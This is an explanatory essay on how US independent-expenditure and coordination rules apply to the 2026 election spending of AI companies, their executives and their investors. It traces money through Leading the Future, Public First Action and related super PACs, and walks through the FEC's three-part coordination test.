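# Can Independent Expenditure Rules Keep AI Companies' Political Spending at Arm's Length?

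## What the law means by independent spending

United States law limits how much anyone may give to a candidate for federal office, but not how much anyone may spend independently to help that candidate. Congress set the contribution limits in the Federal Election Campaign Act, which it passed in 1971 and strengthened in 1974. The Supreme Court struck down most of the limits on spending on First Amendment grounds. Unions, companies, advocacy groups and rich individuals have spent independently on elections ever since. In the 2026 midterms, AI companies, their executives and their investors joined them, on opposing sides of the fight over AI regulation.

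A contribution is money or something else of value that a supporter gives to a campaign. An independent expenditure is spending that expressly urges a candidate's election or defeat and that the spender has not coordinated with a candidate or party. The statutory definition, reproduced in a footnote in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), excludes anything the spender does in concert with the candidate or at the candidate's "request or suggestion".

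Suppose an executive at an AI company wants to spend $1 million supporting one House candidate. An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules. The primary and the general election count separately, so the campaign can accept only $7,000 from the executive. The executive may spend the other $993,000 on television ads telling people to vote for the candidate, provided nobody arranges the ads with the campaign. If the executive and the campaign manager plan the ads together, the $993,000 can become an illegal contribution, depending on a federal test with several parts.

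### The premise in *Buckley*

When Congress set the caps, it had in mind the quid pro quo, a trade of money for an official act. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in the 2026 case, retells the best-known example. The Nixon administration had decided against raising price supports for milk. After meeting industry leaders, the president changed course, and he told his aides that the dairymen should reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase.

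The 1974 amendments limited both contributions and spending. An individual could give a candidate up to $1,000 per election, and an established political committee could give up to $5,000. Nobody outside the campaigns and parties could spend more than $1,000 a year urging votes for or against a candidate, even when acting alone. Senator James Buckley of New York, former senator Eugene McCarthy and several organisations sued. The Supreme Court (1976) kept the caps on contributions but struck down the cap on independent expenditures in *Buckley v. Valeo*.

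The justices rejected the plaintiffs' argument that bribery laws and public disclosure would deal with corrupt gifts well enough. They thought bribery laws reached only the most blatant attempts to buy official action, and disclosure was only a partial measure. They also thought a contribution cap restricted free speech only a little, since a donor who had reached the limit could still speak, volunteer and publish. The spending cap restricted speech much more. It would have made it a crime to buy a quarter-page ad for a candidate in a big-city newspaper.

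The government's side replied that without a spending cap, donors would get around the contribution limit by paying for a candidate's ads themselves. The Supreme Court answered that the Act already counted spending a supporter arranges with a campaign as a contribution, and the rules still rest on that answer. To show which spending counts, the Court quoted a Senate report about a man who buys billboards endorsing a candidate. He makes an independent expenditure if he does it completely on his own, but if he places them in cooperation with the campaign, he has in effect given the candidate the money to buy them.

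The contribution cap covers spending arranged with a candidate. The Court made two claims about spending that isn't arranged this way. It said that such an ad may do the candidate little good and might even backfire, and that the candidate is less likely to have promised anything in return for it.

Both claims are about how campaigns work, and the justices put them tentatively. Independent spending "may well" give little help; it did not "presently appear" to carry dangers comparable to those of large contributions. The claim about value has something to it even now. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that independent spenders have to make an educated guess about what would help, and that broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates, so a super PAC usually pays more for the same airtime. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it gives nothing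 to candidates and does not coordinate with them.)

But a discount per dollar matters less when the number of dollars has no limit. The executive's $993,000 of independent ads would be worth no more to the candidate than the $7,000 contribution only if each independent dollar were worth at most about 0.7 cents in contributions. Nothing in *Buckley* suggests a discount that steep. Its reasoning therefore has to rest mostly on the claim about danger, which depends on the spender and the campaign really staying apart.

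To save the provision from being too vague, the Court read the cap as covering only ads with explicit words of advocacy, such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat". Anyone hoping to buy influence could then avoid the cap by leaving those words out. The justices treated this as another reason to strike the cap down, since it would burden honest speakers and stop few others. They also rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively louder voice, and since then fairness between rich and poor speakers has not been an accepted justification for such limits.

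### From *Buckley* to the super PAC

*Buckley* struck down limits on independent spending, but federal law still barred corporations from using their general funds to urge a vote for or against a candidate. The Supreme Court ended that ban in *Citizens United* (2010), a case that a nonprofit corporation brought over its film about Hillary Clinton. The majority relied on *Buckley*'s reasoning about prearrangement but went further. *Buckley* had judged only how things "presently" appeared, while *Citizens United* concluded without qualification that independent expenditures, including those by corporations, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption".

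As evidence, the majority noted that twenty-six states did not restrict independent spending by for-profit corporations, and that the government did not claim this spending had corrupted politics there. It also noted that the record in an earlier campaign finance case, more than 100,000 pages long, contained no direct example of a vote traded for an expenditure. The lack of direct examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who trade votes for money have every reason to hide it. The same opinion quotes *Buckley*'s remark that the extent of such deals "can never be reliably ascertained".

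The majority's conclusion follows almost automatically from its definitions. It defined corruption as only the exchange of money for political favours. Influence over officials and access to them did not count, because elected representatives naturally favour the people who support them. An independent expenditure was "by definition" one that nobody had coordinated with a candidate. The main question is whether spending that passes the legal test for independence is in practice as separate from candidates as the definition assumes, and the majority did not examine it. The majority conceded that officials giving in to improper influence from such spending would be a cause for concern, but held that Congress could not respond with a ban on speech.

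*Citizens United* let companies buy ads, but it did not settle whether donors could pool unlimited sums in a committee that would buy ads for them. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to make only independent expenditures, wanted to take more from individuals than the limit for political committees allowed. In March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the group. According to Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the judges held that *Citizens United* required them to conclude that the government had no anti-corruption interest in limiting contributions to such a group. The logic is that if independent spending cannot corrupt, contributions that fund only independent spending cannot corrupt either.

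The decision was unanimous, and *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down Caps on Contributions to Independent Expenditure Committees* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2010) called it consistent with the Supreme Court's past decisions on freedom of association. The inference is hard to fault given the premise, but any weakness in the premise also weakens the legal basis for super PACs, the kind of committee that *SpeechNow* made possible. The judges left the caps on direct contributions to candidates in place and upheld the duty to register and report. By the FEC's account, they reasoned that the public has an interest in knowing who speaks about a candidate and who pays for it.

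A super PAC must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) group, a nonprofit named for a section of the tax code, may do some election work and generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Corporations may give unlimited amounts to both, but they may not give treasury money to federal candidates.

The FEC, which enforces these rules, has six members and needs four votes to act. Its structure also stems partly from *Buckley*. According to the FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo* summary, Congress originally had the president, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate choose two commissioners each. The Court held that only the president, with the Senate's consent, could appoint officials with power to enforce the law, and Congress rebuilt the agency in 1976.

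### What changed for parties in 2026

Political parties used to be allowed to pay for ads and other expenses in consultation with their candidates, up to special limits. The 2026 limit for a national party committee was between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate, and between $130,600 and $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. In 2022, JD Vance (then a Senate candidate), Representative Steve Chabot and two Republican party committees challenged the limits. The Supreme Court struck the limits down by six votes to three in *NRSC v. FEC* on 30 June 2026, overruling its 2001 decision that had upheld them.

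Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from the Court's recent cases, which allow Congress to target only quid pro quo corruption or its appearance. A donor seeking such an exchange might send a large gift through the party to get around the limit on gifts to the candidate. Kavanaugh thought other rules already guarded against this. The law limits gifts to parties, treats a gift earmarked for a particular candidate as a gift to that candidate, and requires parties to disclose what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate more or less freely with their nominees, and that no evidence of corruption by that route had emerged.

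Kagan thought the majority had ignored how parties raise money. A candidate, a national party committee and fifty state parties can form a joint fundraising committee and collect a single cheque from a donor. That cheque can total $551,300, made up of $10,000 for each state party, $44,300 for the national committee and $7,000 for the candidate. The state parties can then pass their shares to the national committee, which may now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. The donor need not earmark anything. In her account, the party's part can be purely clerical. In the case before the Court, a party had replied "Received. Will process." when a campaign sent it the invoice for an ad the campaign had produced by itself.

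Kagan's argument about the mechanics is stronger, since the majority never explains how earmarking rules would catch a donor who gives no instructions. Her invoice also illustrates what *Buckley* meant by the value of prearrangement, though with coordinated rather than independent spending. Coordinated spending can pay for exactly what the campaign wants, including catering and rent.

The ruling did not extend this freedom to anyone else. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups, because parties have an especially strong interest in working with their own candidates. The law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* says the restrictions on individuals, PACs and super PACs remain in place. The contribution limits also remain. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm,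 adds that corporations, nonprofits and super PACs still may not contribute to the party accounts that pay for coordinated support.

| Recipient | Most an individual may give, 2025–26 | May it plan ads with the candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | The ads are the candidate's own |
| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year | Yes, but the cost counts as a contribution, which has a limit |
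| National party committee | $44,300 a year | Yes, without limit since 30 June 2026 |
| Super PAC | No limit | No |
| 501(c)(4) group | No limit | No |

Giving to the party has therefore become a more useful way for an AI executive to support a favoured candidate, up to roughly half a million dollars. It cannot replace a super PAC for the executive's company, or for anyone with tens of millions to spend. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups to stay popular with donors generally. It is less certain how long the ban on their coordination will last. Kagan noted that the majority had left it untouched, but warned that anyone following the Court's recent campaign finance decisions "might reasonably beware".

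### Three meanings of "arm's length"

The ban on coordination covers only the relationship between the group that buys an ad and the candidate the ad helps. The word "independent" in "independent expenditure" means only that the group is independent of the candidate.

A political group can be independent of candidates and still take direction from the AI company, executives or investors who fund it. The coordination ban does not require independence from funders. A company may set up a super PAC, supply all its money and choose its races, and since *Citizens United* it may also buy the ads in its own name. The law on contributions has sometimes distinguished between groups that make their own decisions and groups that don't. When the Court decided *Buckley*, the political funds of a corporation's separate divisions could each give a candidate the full $5,000, but only if each fund chose its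 candidates free of the parent company's control. This condition kept a company from multiplying its limit by opening more funds, a concern that does not arise with independent spending because it has no limit.

Bribery law addresses the link between the spending and what the winner later does in office by forbidding an agreed exchange of money for an official act. The Supreme Court held in *NRSC* that Congress may not restrict campaign money to reduce influence, access or gratitude that falls short of such an exchange. The coordination ban affects this link only indirectly, by making a deal harder to arrange. A super PAC can get all its money from one AI company, follow that company's choice of races and back a legislator who will soon vote on the company's bill. Its ads still qualify as independent expenditures if nobody coordinated them with the campaign.

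## How money travels from an AI company to an election ad

Two networks of political groups bought most of the ads in the 2026 election fight over AI regulation. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These two networks account for at least $60 million of that.

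In each network, a central group collects money and passes it to two super PACs, one working on Democratic races and the other on Republican ones, which buy the ads. The same donors can therefore pay for opposite messages. In Utah, an online ad told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI, but Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced both to money from Leading the Future.

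### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Each man gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $75.1 million in receipts for the committee, nearly all of it from these gifts.

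Koltai puts the figure much higher, at $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Counting the founders' $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under their own, would produce exactly that sum. It is also the amount the group planned to spend in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

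The lower total fits the committee's accounts better. Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $50.3 million to the FEC for August to December 2025, almost all from the first round of gifts by those four people. The second round, from Andreessen and Horowitz, brings the total to about $75 million. The committee had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026 and ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

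Of that $52 million, $20 million went to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and $20 million went to American Mission, which works on Republican ones. Both groups also had other, smaller donors. Citation Needed puts independent expenditures at $18.7 million for Think Big and $16.3 million for American Mission. Think Big's total includes $8.2 million spent against Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York.

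A third super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it spent $2.51 million, all of it supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. As of 1 December, its latest financial figures only covered the period up to 30 September, when it had raised nothing. Citation Needed says the super PAC has the same core backers as the rest of the network.

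The remaining $12 million or so had to cover everything else, including whatever Leading the Future gave to Build American AI, its 501(c)(4) arm. Build American AI runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors, so it may have other donors. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed sixteen Republican state legislators and supported them through what it called "paid awareness campaigns" by Build American AI, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker. The tracker found no published amounts for those campaigns, because the nonprofit did not have to report issue ads as election spending.

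### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, to oppose Leading the Future. The group says it had raised $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which puts the group's total at $100 million or more and Anthropic's share at no more than 40 per cent. The group has not named its other donors.

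Public First Action funds three super PACs. According to Koltai, by early November it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. That comes to $24.3 million. The anonymous tracker reports that Public First Action also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC outside its network that opposed a House candidate in California.

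Public First PAC also takes money from individuals, and most of its spending goes to the other two super PACs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million in May 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily to support Bores. Money that passes through two committees is counted in both committees' receipts, so adding up their totals overstates what the network raised.

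The three super PACs spent $23.3 million on independent expenditures, $13.2 million of it for Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

Leading the Future's largest donors are public, while most of Public First Action's are not. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* described this as awkward for a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent. One of the network's named donors, the AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, replied that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is common in Washington, but it still makes it hard for voters to learn who paid for an ad. The same complaint applies to Build American AI, though Leading the Future buys most of its election ads through super PACs.

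### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta uses its own committees and has concentrated on state politics. The anonymous tracker, which has data to 22 June 2026, lists Forge the Future for Texas races and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois races. Meta gave Forge the Future $1.37 million in February, and its committees had spent $1.9 million by June. Two more Meta committees, American Tech Excellence and META California, were dormant but held $45 million and $20 million respectively. Meta had set aside more money than Anthropic gave Public First Action but had spent hardly any of it on ads.

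Google appears in the two networks' records mainly through its staff. The Citation Needed tracker lists $250,000 to the Public First network under Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Because the tracker groups individual donors by employer, this money almost certainly came from employees. Axios also lists Google employees among the donors to Public First PAC. Google has long run a federal PAC funded by employees, as many large companies do.

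Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), but Musk makes his political donations in his own name. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, and FEC filings show that in June 2025 he gave $5 million each to the main super PACs for House and Senate Republicans. Those groups work for a party and have no particular position on AI, and Musk also has interests in rockets, cars and satellites, so counting his gifts as AI money would be a guess.

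### Company, executive and employee money

The law distinguishes among a company's own funds, its executives' personal money and its employees' personal money. Different people decide how to use each, but headlines often attribute all this spending to companies.

| Source of the money | Largest examples | Can it pay for federal election ads? |
|---|---|---|
| Company funds given with a restriction | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | Not under the terms Anthropic announced |
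| Company funds given without one | Meta's $65 million in two dormant committees | Yes, unless the company is a federal contractor |
| Founders and executives | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million; Amodei, $1 million | Yes |
| Other employees | Five Anthropic employees, about $2.15 million | Yes |
| A company's PAC, funded by employees | AnthroPAC | Yes, and it can also give to candidates |

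AnthroPAC is the most conventional of these. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic formed it in April and that employees fund it voluntarily, giving at most $5,000 each per year. A corporation cannot give its own money to a federal candidate, so a PAC like this is the usual way to make a contribution under the company's name.

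Trackers can blur these categories. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", the company's legal name, but the entries beneath it are gifts from Amodei and five other people who work there. The largest after Amodei's is $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. Campaign Legal Center says AI developers and "key individuals" have together given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits to try to elect sympathetic candidates. The gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, Anthropic's $40 million and Meta's $65 million would by themselves add up to $180 million. That total is a fair measure of the industry's political money but not of its election spending, because it would include Meta's idle funds and a gift whose terms forbid use in elections.

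OpenAI has tried hardest to separate itself from an executive's gift. In a June 2026 blog post, it wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views". Brockman says he gave in a personal capacity, and in May he said he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

OpenAI's staff did not find the separation convincing and criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the blog post to them on 1 June. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept "reflecting on the company" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more.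 Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in all, so this cost it $25 million. In July a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC.

Brockman's money was legally personal, but he is president of OpenAI, which has a direct stake in AI law. That connection is relevant to whose interests an ad serves, and the same is true of Amodei's $1 million. It does not prove that either company chose the gift or how it was used. The evidence of company involvement is weaker still for ordinary employees on both sides, since OpenAI staff gave to a group that opposes the one Brockman funded.

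### Donors may direct the group they fund

The law would have let Brockman take a larger role in the group, because the coordination ban does not cover a group's dealings with its donors. A donor may pick the races, approve the scripts, and threaten to stop giving, as long as the donor is not passing on a candidate's wishes.

Foreign nationals, however, may not give to a super PAC or take part in a company's decisions about election spending. This restriction matters to AI companies with many foreign employees and investors.

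A donor who pays in instalments can influence a group without giving any instructions, because a group waiting for a large payment has a reason to avoid upsetting the person who promised it. Leading the Future told reporters in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. Whether the wait changed any of the group's decisions is unknown, but Brockman has said he disagreed with some of them, which suggests he was not choosing every race.

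### The ban on federal contractors

Many AI developers sell to the government, and a separate law limits how those companies may use their own money in politics. Under 52 U.S.C. 30119, a company with a federal contract may not contribute, directly or indirectly, to a party, a political committee, a candidate or "any person for any political purpose or use". The ban starts when contract negotiations begin and lasts until the work is finished or the talks end, whichever is later.

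*Citizens United* did not remove the ban on contributions from federal contractors, which applies to super PACs too. In 2017 Suffolk Construction, a building company with federal contracts, agreed to pay a $34,000 penalty for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton.

In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. SpaceX also has large contracts with NASA and the military. On its face, the ban therefore covers four of the leading developers, or at least the legal entities that signed the contracts. Anthropic's position became less clear after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using its models in late February 2026 and the company went to court. The ban does not cover Meta's spending in Texas and Illinois, whether or not Meta is a contractor, because FEC regulations exempt state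 and local elections.

The ban does not stop a contractor's executives, shareholders and employees from giving their own money, so Brockman, Amodei and Musk may still donate. A contractor's parent or sister company may also be able to give if it is a separate legal entity with enough income of its own. After Chevron Corporation gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC in 2012, the FEC accepted a similar defence because a subsidiary held the federal contracts.

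Transformer describes the AI search company Perplexity as a government contractor and reports that a "technically separate entity" called Perplex AI gave $100,000 to Leading the Future. Under the Chevron approach, the gift may be lawful, depending on which entity holds the government contracts and where Perplex AI got the money.

The ban therefore hinders a developer from writing a large cheque to a super PAC from its own account, but it doesn't stop people who grew rich from the company from giving their own money. It also matters for Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, because a contractor that gave an unrestricted $20 million to a nonprofit that funds super PACs would risk a complaint that it had made an indirect political contribution.

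### What Anthropic's restriction covers

Anthropic (2026) said in July that both of its gifts were exclusively for Public First Action's public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence an election for "federal, state, or local office". Earlier in the year, Transformer quoted a narrower condition, that the first $20 million could not be used to "influence federal elections". Either the February gift's terms always covered state and local races, or Anthropic later described them more broadly than it had at first.

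The wording matters because Public First has also been active in state politics. In May it endorsed Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee and backed the endorsement with a six-figure issue ad, the anonymous tracker reports. Anthropic's money could have paid for that ad under the narrower wording. Under the broader wording, that depends on whether an issue ad that accompanies an endorsement counts as influencing an election. A 501(c)(4) does not have to publish which donor's money paid for what.

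Press accounts have not always made the condition clear. In February, a Bloomberg Government headline wrongly said Anthropic was pledging the money "to Candidates". A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a committee "backed by Anthropic" that was spending $450,000 to support Bores. Anthropic did back the committee's parent organisation, but a reader would naturally conclude that the company had paid for the ads.

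The known figures do not support Citation Needed's claim that Anthropic is the network's main funder, though some of the unnamed donors could be Anthropic employees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) does mention the restriction. *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (Washington Examiner, 2026) notes that the super PAC was free to spend Amodei's personal gift for or against candidates.

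### How a restricted gift can free other money

Reporting the condition does not show how much the condition achieves, because a gift for one purpose can free money for another. Suppose a nonprofit has raised $40 million from donors who set no conditions, and plans to spend $25 million on public education and give $15 million to super PACs. An AI company then gives it $20 million for education only.

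The nonprofit could add the whole gift to its education budget. It could also keep that budget at $25 million, pay for $20 million of it with the company's money, and give super PACs the $20 million from other donors that it would otherwise have spent on education.

| | Before the gift | Gift added to education | Gift replaces other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, from the company | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
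| Education, from other donors | $25 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Super PACs, from other donors | $15 million | $15 million | $35 million |
| Super PACs' share of the total | 37.5% | 25% | 58% |

The nonprofit obeys the restriction in both cases. In the last column, election spending rises by the full amount of the gift even though none of the company's dollars buys an ad. The restriction changes the outcome only if the nonprofit would otherwise have spent less than $20 million on education.

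Tax law limits this kind of shift. A 501(c)(4) must work primarily for social welfare, and helping or opposing candidates does not count as social welfare. The Internal Revenue Service has never put a number on "primarily". Many lawyers take it to mean that less than half of the group's spending can be political, and cautious ones advise a lower share. Under a limit of half, the nonprofit in the example could not raise its political share to 58 per cent, but it could give the super PACs just under $30 million, about $15 million more than it had planned.

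The gift can also raise the amount the nonprofit may spend on elections under the same limit. Without the gift, the nonprofit could have spent just under $20 million of its $40 million budget on elections. With the gift, its budget is $60 million and the ceiling rises to just under $30 million. Each extra dollar it spends on education allows it to spend almost one more on elections, provided the election money comes from other donors.

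Neither the restriction nor the tax limit seems to have constrained Public First Action much. By the group's own count, donors other than Anthropic had given it at least $60 million by the end of June, enough to cover its $24.8 million in known gifts to super PACs more than twice over. Those gifts equal about a quarter of the roughly $100 million the group had raised by late July. Without Anthropic's money, the share would have been roughly two fifths. The share could be higher under the tax test, which is based on the group's spending rather than the money it raised and counts all its political activity.

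The timing of the transfers slightly supports the idea that Anthropic's money freed other funds. Citation Needed lists only $50,000 going from Public First Action to its super PACs before February 2026. Anthropic's first gift became public on 12 February, and between 17 and 24 February Public First Action sent the super PACs $5.5 million. A group that had just covered its education budget might do this, but the network was also active in Texas and North Carolina, which held primaries on 3 March, so it would have needed money in late February anyway.

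There is still a good case that the restriction matters, because it limits Public First Action's election spending to what other donors provide. Without them, it could not have bought any election ads, even with Anthropic's $40 million, whereas Leading the Future could have run its entire campaign on money from four people. The restriction also applies close to an election, when the temptation to break it is greatest. The second gift arrived in July, a little over three months before the general election, and the group could not spend it on a close race. If Anthropic was a federal contractor when it gave, the restriction may also have kept the gift lawful.

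## The federal test for coordination

Once money reaches a super PAC, the main legal limit on how the group spends it is the ban on coordinating with candidates. The statute describes coordination as spending "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate or at the candidate's request or suggestion.

In 2002 Congress ordered the FEC to write new coordination rules that did not depend on proof of an agreement between the spender and the campaign. The rules also had to cover shared consultants, former campaign staff, reprinted campaign material and substantial discussions about an ad. The FEC's test for ads is in the federal regulation *What is a “coordinated communication”?* (11 CFR 109.21). The test has three parts: who paid for the ad, what it says and when it runs, and how the spender and the campaign dealt with each other. An ad is a coordinated communication only if it meets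 all three.

### Payment and content

An ad meets the payment part if someone other than the candidate's side pays for any of it. Every super PAC ad does.

The content part has five standards, and an ad needs to meet only one of them.

| Standard | What meets it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Electioneering communication | A broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a candidate and targets that candidate's voters | 30 days before a primary, 60 days before a general election |
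| Reference to a candidate | A public communication that refers to a candidate and runs in the candidate's state or district | House and Senate: 90 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. President: from 120 days before the state's primary until the general election |
| Republication | A public communication that reuses the campaign's own material | Any time |
| Express advocacy | A public communication that urges a vote for or against a candidate | Any time |
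| Functional equivalent of express advocacy | A public communication with no other reasonable interpretation than as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate | Any time |

Similar windows apply to ads that mention only a party. The rules define "public communication" to cover television, radio, newspapers, magazines, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and "general public political advertising", a catch-all that the FEC has interpreted several times.

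Inside the 90-day window, an ad can meet the content part of the test without taking sides, for example by asking people in a district to phone their representative about an AI bill. In 2026 the window for the general election opened on 5 August. In Texas and North Carolina, which held primaries on 3 March, the primary window opened on 3 December 2025. A House candidate there who avoided a runoff was therefore outside both windows for five months, from the primary until 5 August.

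### Conduct

The conduct part concerns contact between the campaign and whoever pays for the ad. The regulation lists six kinds:

- Request or suggestion: the campaign asks for the ad or suggests it, or the spender suggests it and the campaign assents.
- Material involvement: the campaign plays a material part in decisions about the ad's content, audience, medium, outlet, timing, or size and length.
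- Substantial discussion: the campaign tells the spender about its plans, projects, activities or needs, and the information is material to making or placing the ad.
- Common vendor: the spender hires a firm that did certain work for the campaign in the previous 120 days, and the firm uses or passes on what it learned there.
- Former employee: someone who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days does the same for a new employer or client.
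- Republication: a group reuses material that the campaign produced. For requests, involvement and discussions, only what the campaign does after producing the material counts.

Any one of the first five is enough to meet the conduct part. Republication only adjusts how the others apply, so a super PAC that copies a campaign's leaflet does not meet the conduct part merely because the campaign wrote it.

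The regulation also covers contact with a candidate's opponent, so a super PAC cannot plan an attack ad with the candidate the ad would help. It covers discussions with party committees as well, so a super PAC cannot safely get a campaign's plans from the party. Parties are an obvious source of that information now that they are free to plan ads with their candidates.

The test has several exceptions. Most of the standards do not apply to information from public sources, and a consulting firm can protect itself with a written firewall between its teams. A candidate may answer questions about policy, so a super PAC can send every candidate in a state a questionnaire about AI regulation and spend millions supporting those whose answers it likes, provided nobody discusses the campaign's plans or needs.

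### What follows when an ad meets all three parts

The cost of a coordinated ad counts as an in-kind contribution, which is a contribution of goods or services instead of money. An individual who pays for the ad is subject to the same $3,500 limit as one who writes the campaign a cheque. A corporation or a super PAC may not pay for it. The campaign has to report the ad's value as money it received and spent, and it breaks the law if it knowingly accepts an illegal contribution.

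The campaign is not liable when the only contact was through a common vendor or former employee. The FEC's guide *Coordinated communications* explains that the spender is still responsible in these cases. The rule seems fair to a campaign that didn't know what its old pollster was doing, but it lowers the campaign's incentive to find out what former pollsters are doing.

Suppose executives at an AI developer fund a super PAC, and the super PAC pays $400,000 for a television ad in the district of an imaginary House member, Ellen Marsh. The ad praises her vote for a national AI law and ends with "Vote for Ellen Marsh". The super PAC's staff have never spoken to her campaign. They guess that the campaign will save its money for the final weeks, so they book airtime for the first half of October.

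The ad meets the payment part because the super PAC paid for it. It meets the content part because it asks for votes, though naming a candidate in her district about a month before the election would have been enough. It doesn't meet the conduct part because there was no contact. The ad is therefore an independent expenditure, and the super PAC could lawfully have spent $4 million on it.

Suppose Marsh's campaign manager calls the super PAC's director before the super PAC books the airtime and says the campaign can't afford television until the middle of October. The director relies on this and books the same two weeks. The call is a substantial discussion because the manager told the director about a campaign need, and that information was material to the ad's timing. The ad therefore becomes a $400,000 illegal contribution, even though the manager didn't ask for it and the two made no agreement.

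Viewers would see the same ad on the same days in both cases, and neither the ad nor the super PAC's published accounts would reveal the call.

### Ads before the window

Suppose the same super PAC had run its ad in June, after a March primary, and ended it with "Call Ellen Marsh and thank her for her vote". The campaign manager could then have asked for the ad, approved the script and picked the stations. June is outside both windows, and the ad can reasonably be interpreted as a comment on a vote in Congress. Unless it reuses campaign material, it meets none of the content standards, so it would not count as coordinated, despite the phone calls.

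The FEC has had trouble defending this gap in court. Its 2002 rule used a window of 120 days before any election. Outside the window, an ad could count as coordinated only if it expressly asked for votes or reused campaign material. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FEC had not justified the 120-day cutoff and had permitted a "coordinated communication free-for-all" for much of each election cycle. The FEC then studied when television ads had run in the 2004 elections and shortened the window for congressional races to 90 days.

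The court ruled against the FEC again in 2008. The judges accepted that the agency could regulate more strictly close to an election because the vast majority of ads ran then, according to the FEC's account in the Federal Register (2010). But a significant number ran earlier, and very few ads from either period used words such as "vote for". The judges said a candidate could ask a wealthy supporter to pay for early ads that avoided such words, and the FEC would do nothing even if their signed contract appeared on the front page of *The New York Times*.

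The FEC responded in 2010 by adding the functional equivalent standard, which applies all year. It took the standard from Supreme Court cases, including one about radio ads by Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group. In one ad, the group complained about delays to judicial nominations and told listeners to contact Senators Feingold and Kohl. The Court held that this was not the functional equivalent of asking for votes.

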